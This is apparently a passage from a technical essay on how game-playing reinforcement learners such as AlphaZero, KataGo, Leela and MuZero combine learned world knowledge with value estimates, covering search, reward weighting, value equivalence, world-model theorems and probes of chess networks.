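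Sharing the trunk made the network slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results. It also raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points, about as much as the residual blocks did.

Part of that gain came from speed. Each player had five seconds per move, and a program with two trunks has to run both, so it examines fewer positions. Silver and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, that training on both tasks pushes the trunk towards a representation that serves both. The lower error in predicting results supports this explanation, since that error does not depend on how many positions the program examines.

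Value is also harder to learn from limited data than move choice, because a whole game yields only one result. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo's separate value network on human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones, a sign that it had memorised results. A combined network had errors of 0.177 and 0.185. But it also had more layers and was trained with the value term at a hundredth of its usual weight, so sharing may not explain all of the improvement.

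### One simulation of the search

AlphaGo Zero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program builds a tree of positions from the current one, and each pass through the tree is a *simulation*. For every move in the tree, the program stores the policy head's probability $P$, the number of visits so far $N$, and the average value $Q$ of the positions those visits reached. At each step of a simulation, it takes the move with the highest total of

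$$Q + c_{\text{puct}}\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ counts the visits to all the moves in that position and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the program explores. The second part is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. In this example there have been 16 visits and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
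|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The simulation takes move B, although A has the better average. The rules determine the new position and the legal replies. The program then picks a reply by applying the same formula from the opponent's side, and continues this way until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. There it runs the network once. The policy head provides $P$ for each move from the new position, and the value head estimates the result.

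Suppose the estimate is 0.45 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The program passes it back along the path, reversing the sign at each of the opponent's moves. B's average becomes $(3 \times 0.05 + 0.45)/4 = 0.15$, which is now higher than A's.

If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the board by the rules and passes back the true result instead of an estimate. During play, the program uses the reward only at this point. Early in a game of Go, a search of 1,600 simulations almost always has to rely on estimates.

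In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, the visit counts also become the target $\pi$ for the policy head, so each generation of the network learns to predict the results of the previous generation's search.

Search accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. Its rating was 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the policy head's top choice. Looking ahead a single move also helps. When Monroe and colleagues had Leela's network play the policy head's top choice, its rating was 2,374, on a scale not comparable with DeepMind's. When they used the rules to try every legal move and picked the one with the best predicted result, the same network's rating was 2,466. The two heads sometimes rank different moves first, even though they share a trunk.

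### KataGo predicts how the board will end up

In Go, a player scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end. White also receives *komi*, usually 7.5 points, for moving second. If Black ends with 184 points on the board and White with 177, White wins by half a point, but AlphaGo Zero's value head is trained only on the fact that White won.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also has one output that predicts who will own each point on the board and another that gives a probability for each possible final score (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). According to Wu, this helps because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. If the network predicted that it would keep a corner and it lost that corner, the ownership target shows that the error was there.

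Wu measured the effect by training versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. The full version reached 1,329 Elo. The version without the ownership and score targets reached 1,139, a level the full version reached with about three-fifths as much training. Removing any of the other five techniques Wu tested made less difference.

The network learns to predict who will own a corner from games in which both sides try to win, so its prediction depends on that goal. If White wanted to lose, White might not defend the corner, and the prediction would be wrong. Ownership still looks more like a fact than "White is winning" does, because the score can be counted from it and the goal only determines which scores count as a win.

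KataGo's network also receives the komi and some of the rules, such as which repetitions are illegal, as inputs. Wu varied these during training. Changing the komi slightly changes the goal, since lowering it from 7.5 to 6.5 would turn a half-point win for White into a half-point loss. The network can adjust to such a change without retraining. Most training games had a komi within a few points of 7, and a small share had more extreme values to give the network some experience of them.

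### Changing the weights on outcomes

AlphaGo Zero's reward treats a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. Wu wanted KataGo to be more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where the weaker player gets a head start, so its search also gives some weight to the score. For a final lead of $x$ points on a board of width $b$, the total utility is

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}}\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

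Before each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the lead it currently predicts. The curve is steepest there and flattens further out, so the program is rewarded for picking up likely points but gains little by taking risks for a huge margin.

Suppose KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points on a full-size board. Move A offers a 95% chance of winning and an expected lead of 5 points. Move B offers 93% and 20 points. If only wins and losses count, A is worth 0.90 and B is worth 0.86. If $c_{\text{score}}$ is 0.5, and we ignore uncertainty in the score, A's total falls to 0.82 and B's rises to 1.01. KataGo would then choose B, accepting a chance of winning two percentage points lower for an expected lead 15 points larger.

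A user can change these weights in a text file. The sample file, *gtp_example.cfg*, shows default weights of 1.0 on winning and 0.10 and 0.30 on two score terms. Other lines set the value of a draw and of a game that endless repetition leaves without a result. Another setting makes KataGo play as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent. This changes the values of positions but not the goal, because a position's value depends on who will be playing it.

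Leela's developers made a similar range of choices possible in chess. Like AlphaZero's, Leela's value head originally predicted a single expected score, with a draw counted as half a win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), Leela began predicting the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately in July 2019. A classical engine lacks this estimate, which it needs to distinguish a wild position from a dead draw.

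Suppose the network predicts that one move leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 65% and a loss 5%, and that another leads to a win 45%, a draw 30% and a loss 25%. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the moves are worth 0.25 and 0.20, so the safer move is better. If a draw is worth −0.5 instead, the network's predictions stay the same, but the moves are worth −0.075 and 0.05, so the riskier move is better.

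*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes Leela's own contempt setting, which instead adjusts the three probabilities to match a rating advantage that the user enters. The engine then rates open positions as more promising but still rates a dead draw as a draw. Like KataGo's strength setting, this changes the assumed strength of the players, not the reward.

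In both programs, the user can only reweight outcomes that the network already predicts. No weighting of wins, draws and losses would make Leela play to get rid of all its pieces, because none of its outputs estimates which player would do that first.

A programmer could use KataGo's ownership output to write a utility that rewards owning the top left corner, whatever happens elsewhere. The search would look for moves that secure the corner, but the estimates at the end of each simulation would still assume that both players go back to trying to win the game. A negative weight on winning would have the same problem, which is why sign reversal failed in the stone game.

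### When separate networks do better

Even in Go, the two heads benefit from slightly different training data. The value head learns best from many games, since each game yields only one result, while the policy head learns best from long searches, which leave time for fewer games. Wu compromised by playing most moves after a short search and training only on the positions that received a long one. Without this method, KataGo needed 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

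In other kinds of reinforcement learning, the conflict can be serious enough to justify separate networks. *Phasic Policy Gradient*, by Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), keeps the policy (the *actor*) and the value estimate (the *critic*) in separate networks for most of training so that they don't interfere, and periodically transfers some of what the critic has learned to the actor's network. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, it needed fewer frames to learn than a standard algorithm.

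Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that estimating value takes more information than choosing actions. Two levels may require the same moves, but if one is longer, scenes that look the same can have different values. A network shared between both tasks can then learn to recognise individual levels by irrelevant details such as the background, and these details also influence its actions. Their method, IDAAC, uses separate networks and trains the one that chooses actions to ignore such details. It set a new record on unseen Procgen levels.

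A shared trunk is less likely to fail in this way in Go, because every game uses the same kind of board. Whether a group of stones will survive also matters to both the next move and the result.

Garcin and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the actor and critic learn when they have separate networks. The actor's network specialised in information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specialised in value and in *dynamics*, meaning how the environment changes from one moment to the next. Much of the knowledge of how the world works was therefore in the same network as the evaluation of outcomes.

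The critic in these agents guides training, but the finished agent acts on the policy alone, so replacing the critic afterwards would not change its behaviour. AlphaZero, by contrast, still uses its value head to guide the search during play.

### Does AlphaZero aim at the reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and the writer gwern disagree about what this design implies for AlphaZero's goal. Turner argues that when a system learns an evaluator from a reward signal and then searches with it, the whole system does not necessarily aim at the reward. It might aim at something that was correlated with reward during training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would accept that the program aims at reward if most of its power came from searching on true rewards, but denies that it does.

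gwern replies that the search converges on the true results. With enough simulations it reaches the end of every line, real scores replace the network's estimates, and any errors wash out. On this view the network is a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the search from working everything out. gwern also points to behaviour. Go programs of this type were known for giving up territory when ahead to make a win safer, as one would expect if their search counted only wins and losses.

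The convergence argument is sound for a finite game if the search keeps trying every legal move. How well it describes a real program depends on the number of simulations, and two studies have measured programs against perfect play at different numbers of simulations.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on about 20.7 million chess endgame positions with three or four pieces, for which tablebases give the exact result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. Added up over the nine types of endgame, the mistakes were:

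| Network | Policy head alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

With the strong network, 400 simulations removed 98.5% of the mistakes, as gwern's account predicts. But the strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the early network made with 400 simulations, so a better cache reduced mistakes more than that amount of search did.

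Individual positions show the change from one regime to the other. In one position, pushing a pawn wins and a king move only draws. The policy head slightly preferred the pawn move, but the value head rated the king move higher. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela played the king move. From about 2,700 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela pushed the pawn. In another position, Leela needed around 12,000 simulations to overcome a wrong estimate.

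These endgames favour gwern's side because a forced win is often within reach. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used Go endgame puzzles that an exact solver can handle, some with very long solutions. The hardest were 22 published problems, each of which White can win by half a point, and a modified version of each. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the published problems without search and 74% with 100 visits (roughly 100 simulations).

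Husna and Müller then doubled the budget ten times, to 102,400 visits. The success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a deeper search. In another, it failed even with more than 200,000 visits, and by then almost all of them were going to a losing move. Some of the fluctuation may be chance, since there were so few problems. Still, more search did not reliably bring KataGo closer to the true result, because its estimates for winning and losing moves were too similar to guide the search.

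One pattern in the mistakes resembles Turner's example. According to Husna and Müller, KataGo often prefers a simple capture to a move worth slightly more. That could mean that it places some value on captures for their own sake, or just that it is bad at comparing moves of nearly equal value. AlphaGo Zero's training history favours the second explanation. After three hours of training it played greedily to capture stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. Training on real results corrected the early preference for captures, but it doesn't correct a mistake that rarely changes who wins.

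Turner is right about the mechanism at the search budgets programs actually use, since the evaluator determines most moves played far from the end of the game. But following an imperfect estimate of winning does not give a program a different goal. To show that a program has a different goal, one would need to find errors that consistently favour one thing, such as captures, even when the network predicts that this will lose the game.

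## When the rules are learned too, and why the number of goals matters

AlphaZero's search uses ordinary code to apply the rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead searches with a learned substitute for the rules, trained only to predict rewards, results and good moves.

### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero from three learned functions:

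$$s^0 = h(\text{board}), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The *representation* function $h$ turns the current board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The *dynamics* function $g$ takes a hidden state and a move, produces the next hidden state, and predicts any reward the move earns. The *prediction* function $f$ turns a hidden state into a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's two heads do.

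AlphaZero's search runs the network on each new board it reaches. MuZero runs $h$ only once, on the real board. To consider a move, it runs $g$ and then $f$, and to consider a reply, it runs $g$ again on the hidden state it just produced. It never receives the boards these imagined moves would lead to.

During training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and the next five moves played. After each move, it compares its predicted policy with the search's choice, its predicted value with the game's result, and its predicted reward with the actual reward, which in a board game is zero until the final move. Training then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors. Nothing in this process requires the hidden state to match the board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally,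 the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its learned model was as good as the real rules for winning at Go, even in searches of ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than those used in training.

The rewards and results of one game shaped both MuZero's model of the game, $g$, and its evaluator, $f$, although a diagram shows them as separate parts. $g$ itself also predicts reward. To make MuZero play the losing game, one could attach a new $f$, but it would work only if the hidden states happened to contain the information that game requires.

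### When two worlds count as the same model

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model like MuZero's needs to get right. In their definition, a model $m$ consists of the rewards and the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Suppose $v$ is a list of estimated values, one for each state. A policy $\pi$ and a model can update this list by looking one step ahead:

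$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Two models $m$ and $\tilde m$ are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value lists $\mathcal{V}$ if they always produce the same update:

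$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The stone game is a small example. It has no discount, and $v(S')$ has a minus sign in front of it because the opponent moves next. Suppose that taking the last stone wins, and that a model's only mistake is to predict that taking two stones from a pile of four leaves one stone instead of two. The opponent wins from either pile, so the mistake changes no values. For this goal, the wrong model and the true one are value equivalent under every policy, and a program that plans with the wrong model plays perfectly.

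| Goal | True result: two stones left | Model's prediction: one stone left |
|---|---|---|
| Last stone wins | Opponent wins | Opponent wins |
| Last stone loses | Opponent wins | Opponent loses |

The mistake in the learned rules is harmless under the first goal, but it matters if the goal changes to avoiding the last stone. A program using this model would then evaluate a pile of four as won for the player to move, when it is lost. With five stones, the winning move is to take one and leave four, but the program would evaluate both of its moves as losing.

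Adding the second goal's values to $\mathcal{V}$ rules out this wrong model. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow as policies and value lists are added, and they calculate how fast it shrinks. In an environment with ten states, ten value lists are enough to leave only the true model, if no list is a weighted sum of the others and the policies together try every action in every state. A single goal constrains what an agent must know about the world far less.

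### What trained MuZero models contain

A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), connects this theory to MuZero by showing that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss limits how far the model can be from value equivalence. In practice, trained models fall short even of this standard. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They gave each learned model sequences of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total. The predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily over the five or ten steps that the models were trained to predict, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy.

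The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and found that the model's predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

Next, He and colleagues tested how well the models supported planning from scratch by removing the learned policy's guidance from the search and replacing the value network's estimates with random playouts inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than the same search using the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks,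 but not in Breakout. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a trained MuZero a new reward. He and colleagues did not try changing the reward, but a new goal would often require actions that the old policy rarely chose, and the model is least reliable for those actions. MuZero's strong results in long Go searches don't rule out this problem, because its policy guided those searches too.

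To see what the hidden states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a *decoder*, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. In 9×9 Go and in gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed clear when MuZero predicted a few moves ahead, but were blurry by 20 moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing.

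These pictures do not show whether an ordinary MuZero stores the board, because training with the decoder encouraged the network to store it. Agents trained with the decoder were no weaker at board games, rating 1,089 at Go and 1,049 at gomoku, against 1,000 for those trained without it. But when Guei and colleagues varied the weight on the decoder and on a related training term, the Go rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the gains may be due to chance.

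Their decoder also showed that MuZero's search sometimes breaks the rules. In one gomoku game, the search included a move onto an occupied point. Another branch continued after Black had won, and White completed five in a row on the next move. The decoded boards for such impossible positions were blurry, but the value still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

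MuZero can also encode the same situation in two different ways. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the hidden states that $h$ computes from real observations with those that $g$ predicts for the same moments. The two sets occupied completely different regions, because no part of the training loss makes them agree. A probe trained on states from real observations might therefore fail on predicted ones.

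### Dreamer also learns to predict what it will see

Dreamer, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested on more than 150 tasks, has a more independent model of the world. It consists of a world model, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses actions. The world model compresses each image into a compact state and predicts the next state. From each state it also has to reconstruct the image $x$, and predict the reward $r$ and whether the episode continues, $c$. If $z$ and $h$ are the two parts of the compact state, the loss for these predictions is

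$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x \mid z,h) \;-\; \ln p(r \mid z,h) \;-\; \ln p(c \mid z,h)$$

Only the reward term depends directly on the goal. The image term penalises the model for losing information about anything visible, including things that earn no reward.

The actor and critic learn from sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. During play, the actor chooses actions without search. This design made Dreamer the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of easier tasks.

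Hafner and colleagues tested which signals the world model needed. On 14 tasks, they blocked either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping its internal states. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) later replaced reconstruction with prediction of the model's own next internal representation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes a pretraining stage in which a separate predictor learns the task's rewards, but the rewards cannot change the world model.

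According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the benefit of such models is that a builder can define a new reward without relearning the dynamics. Dreamer's actor and critic would still have to be retrained for the new goal, although they could do much of this in imagination. The world model's accuracy also depends on the experience it was trained on, and an agent trained to dig for diamonds might have seen very little fishing.

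### Successor features make the goal a list of weights

*Successor features* are a more direct way to separate the goal, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The features $\phi$ describe what happens at each step, and the weights $w$ define the goal. The agent learns to predict the total of each feature that it will collect if it takes action $a$ and then follows a policy $\pi$:

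$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

$Q^\pi$ is the value of taking the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) describes this as splitting one learning problem into two, learning which features to expect under the current policy and learning how much reward they bring.

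Suppose an agent in a maze collects coins and gems, and has learned to collect as many coins as possible. It comes to a junction. If it goes left and then follows its usual policy, it will collect four coins and one gem. If it goes right, it will collect two coins and three gems. With no discount, the values are:

| Path | ψ (coins, gems) | Value if only coins count, w = (1, 0) | Value if only gems count, w = (0, 1) |
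|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Right | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

Changing two numbers makes the agent turn right instead of left, with no further training. Leela's separate predictions of wins, draws and losses work in much the same way.

Now suppose the left path soon reaches another junction, where one branch has the four coins and one gem and the other has eight gems and no coins. A gem collector should go left. But the old policy would always take the branch with the coins, so $\psi$ for the left path includes only one gem. The agent therefore goes right and gets three gems instead of eight. The new weights are correct, but they multiply predictions for an agent that goes back to collecting coins after its next step. The same problem arose with the idea of making KataGo fight for one corner.

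One remedy is to store successor features for several policies and use whichever set predicts the most reward under the new weights. If the agent had once trained to collect gems, it would have a second prediction for the left path, (0, 8), and would go left. So an agent that has practised more goals copes better with a new one. But no choice of weights can help if the goal concerns something the features leave out, such as how much noise the agent makes.

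The agent adapts less easily to a change in the world than to a change in the weights. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) describes $\psi$ as a summary of the dynamics that one policy produces. This summary does not store the layout of the maze separately. If a new wall blocked the path to the eight gems, the agent would have to relearn every prediction that depended on that path.

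### Why an agent with one task may drop the rest

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that fully separating knowledge from evaluation has two drawbacks, so we should not expect agents to do it by default. His argument concerns whether a finished agent can switch goals while it runs, not whether people can build agents with any goal they like.

One drawback of keeping an agent's world model and goal fully separate is that the agent would have to plan afresh at every step, which takes more computation. Most agents instead store the results of planning in a policy or a value function, which is much faster to use but works for only one goal. MuZero used 800 simulations per move when it searched in board games. In Atari games, it still performed well when it just followed its learned policy, which takes a single simulation.

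The other disadvantage is that an agent that might receive any goal has to learn and remember whatever any goal could require. An agent with one reward can ignore information that doesn't affect that reward, but, as Millidge points out, that information is then unavailable for other goals. The wrong model of the stone game is a very small example of this. Grimm and colleagues give a formal reason for leaving information out. When a model is too limited to represent the world exactly, training it to match the world as closely as possible can miss a simpler model that would have given perfect values.

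Dreamer is evidence against treating this as a general rule. Each of its agents had a single task, yet they performed better because they learned to reconstruct images full of detail that the task might not need. KataGo also learned faster when it predicted who would own each point on the board. Rewards can be rare, as with diamonds in Minecraft, whereas every frame gives the agent something to predict. Dropping irrelevant information saves capacity, but keeping some of it can speed up learning. Which effect is larger depends on whether capacity or useful feedback is scarcer, and on whether the designer chose to train the agent on anything besides reward.

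Millidge's efficiency argument also applies less to agents that must handle many tasks. One reader of the essay replied that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, can pursue any goal that was plausible in their training data. For such an agent, information irrelevant to one goal will often matter to another.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show how to recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

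The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent can see the full state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives its goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so a smaller $\delta$ means a better agent.

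We can recover the model by asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a sticky door works 30% of the time, and we want to infer this from its behaviour. We ask it to try the door ten times and let it choose between two goals, succeeding at most $r$ times or succeeding more than $r$ times. Its first action signals its choice. When $r$ is 2, succeeding more than twice has a 62% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. When $r$ is 3, succeeding at most three times has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. The switch at 3 out of 10 suggests that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

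If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the error is at most

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.3$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error limit is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) on every goal up to depth 1,001 must reveal the probability to within about 0.07. Long tasks require accurate knowledge because small errors add up. Very rare events are an exception, since the permitted error can be larger than the probability itself.

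At depth 1 the theorem gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about one-step goals under the weaker assumption that the agent is competent on average rather than at every goal.

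An average may be enough in practice too. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

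Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. It also shows that, for agents that do not act at random, choices between just two sequences are enough, whereas the original goals combine a huge number of sequences.

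A few goals may be enough to recover an agent's model of the world if its values are available as well as its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm from the values of an agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Values are more informative than choices because they give a number for every action, including the ones the agent rejects. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher scores also had more accurate models, with a correlation of −0.98 between score and model error.

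### Why this does not cover a chess engine

A chess engine has one goal, winning, and no input for asking it to choose between others, such as bringing the bishop to a3 or losing both rooks. Its moves show only which moves it rates best for winning, and, as in the stone game, the same winning moves can fit more than one set of rules. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related limit for agents in general: where an agent is not competent at the relevant goals, one can construct a different model of the world that fits the same behaviour.

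Chess also breaks a basic assumption of the theorem, that a player can get from any position to any other, because captured pieces do not return.

This doesn't settle what a chess engine has learned. The theorem gives a minimum that agents with many goals must learn, and an agent with one goal may learn much more than it needs. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss such knowledge and that probes may find it, as probes have in networks trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello.

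Even where the theorem applies, the world model need not be a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information; the agent may not use it to plan. For example, an agent could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every situation. Someone could use the either-or questions to recover the whole environment from this table, including the 30% chance of opening the door, even though no row contains that number. If the door began to open only 10% of the time, someone could update a planner's explicit model by changing one number, but would have to correct every row of the table in which the door affects the best action.

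Changing the goal is easy if the table already includes the new one. Any other goal has no row to look up, even though the table contains all the information needed to work out what to do. To use that information, somebody would have to extract the model from the table and build a planner.

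## Where board facts and value appear inside trained networks

A network's moves can't reveal everything it has learned, so researchers have looked inside chess and Othello networks for facts about the board and estimates of the game's outcome. They have found both, and in chess the simplest facts tend to appear in earlier layers than the estimates.

### Stockfish's terms inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. The network's trunk has 20 layers, each outputting 16,384 numbers. For each layer of each copy, they trained linear probes to predict properties of the position from that layer's output. Many of these properties were terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as mobility, king safety and threats. The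 researchers defined another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

AlphaZero's input already contains the whole position, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the input. If a probe predicted a property better from a layer than from the input, the network had made that property easier to read. They scored numerical properties by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

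Early in training, probes predicted Stockfish's total score very poorly. They improved after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. So by the middle of the trunk, one direction gives a rough overall evaluation of the position. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept improving through the later layers, so the network is still processing facts about the board after that point.

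Facts and judgements therefore appear in the same layers of AlphaZero. They may still lie along different directions within a layer, but these probes can't show whether they do, partly because many of Stockfish's terms combine facts with judgements. The threats term, for example, gives each threat on the board a number of points and adds them up. If a probe predicts this term poorly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently from Stockfish.

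### Recovering the piece values

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

$$v \approx \tanh\left(w_P\,\Delta P + w_N\,\Delta N + w_B\,\Delta B + w_R\,\Delta R + w_Q\,\Delta Q + b\right)$$

Tanh maps any total into the value head's range. Shannon chose his weights by judgement, whereas McGrath and colleagues fitted theirs to AlphaZero's output. After about 128,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, the fitted weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

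A second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms instead of piece counts. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to do so from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, noticed much the same order in games between the saved copies before he saw these results. The copy from 16,000 steps lost games because it misjudged material, while the copy from 32,000 steps evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on its king.

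This regression relates the board to the network's final output without examining the layers in between. It shows that AlphaZero's evaluations depend on piece counts roughly as a chess player's do, but a network that mixed piece counts and evaluations together internally could give exactly the same regression weights.

### When the queen is about to fall

The probe's mistakes provide more information about what happens inside the trunk. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

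Suppose the two sides have equal material and White can take Black's queen for nothing. Stockfish's formula may give a score near 0, but AlphaZero's network, which predicts the result of the game, should give one close to a win for White. The difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish's search continues through captures before it relies on the formula, so the formula can count the queen as still on the board. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

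So the direction that best matches a hand-written judgement also responds to a fact about what White can do next. Deleting that direction to remove the judgement would probably also remove some information about the capture. McGrath and colleagues didn't try this, and they stress that their results are correlations. They also point out that it is hard to change one fact in a chess position while holding the others fixed. For example, if a queen shields its king from a rook, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

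### Properties that fade in later layers

In well-trained copies of AlphaZero, some properties, including Stockfish's terms for threats and material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The plain difference in piece counts, however, became easier to read with depth, so the results only partly fit a simple picture in which facts go in and judgements come out. Some exact facts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to read at every depth. This may be because the method penalised probes for using many of the network's numbers, and facts about pawns may require many, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

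In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a stronger version of this fading. They probed an 18-layer chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares deep in enemy territory), using 1,500 expert-labelled positions. Linear probes were 70 to 85% accurate in layers 2 to 5 but only 50 to 65% by layer 15.

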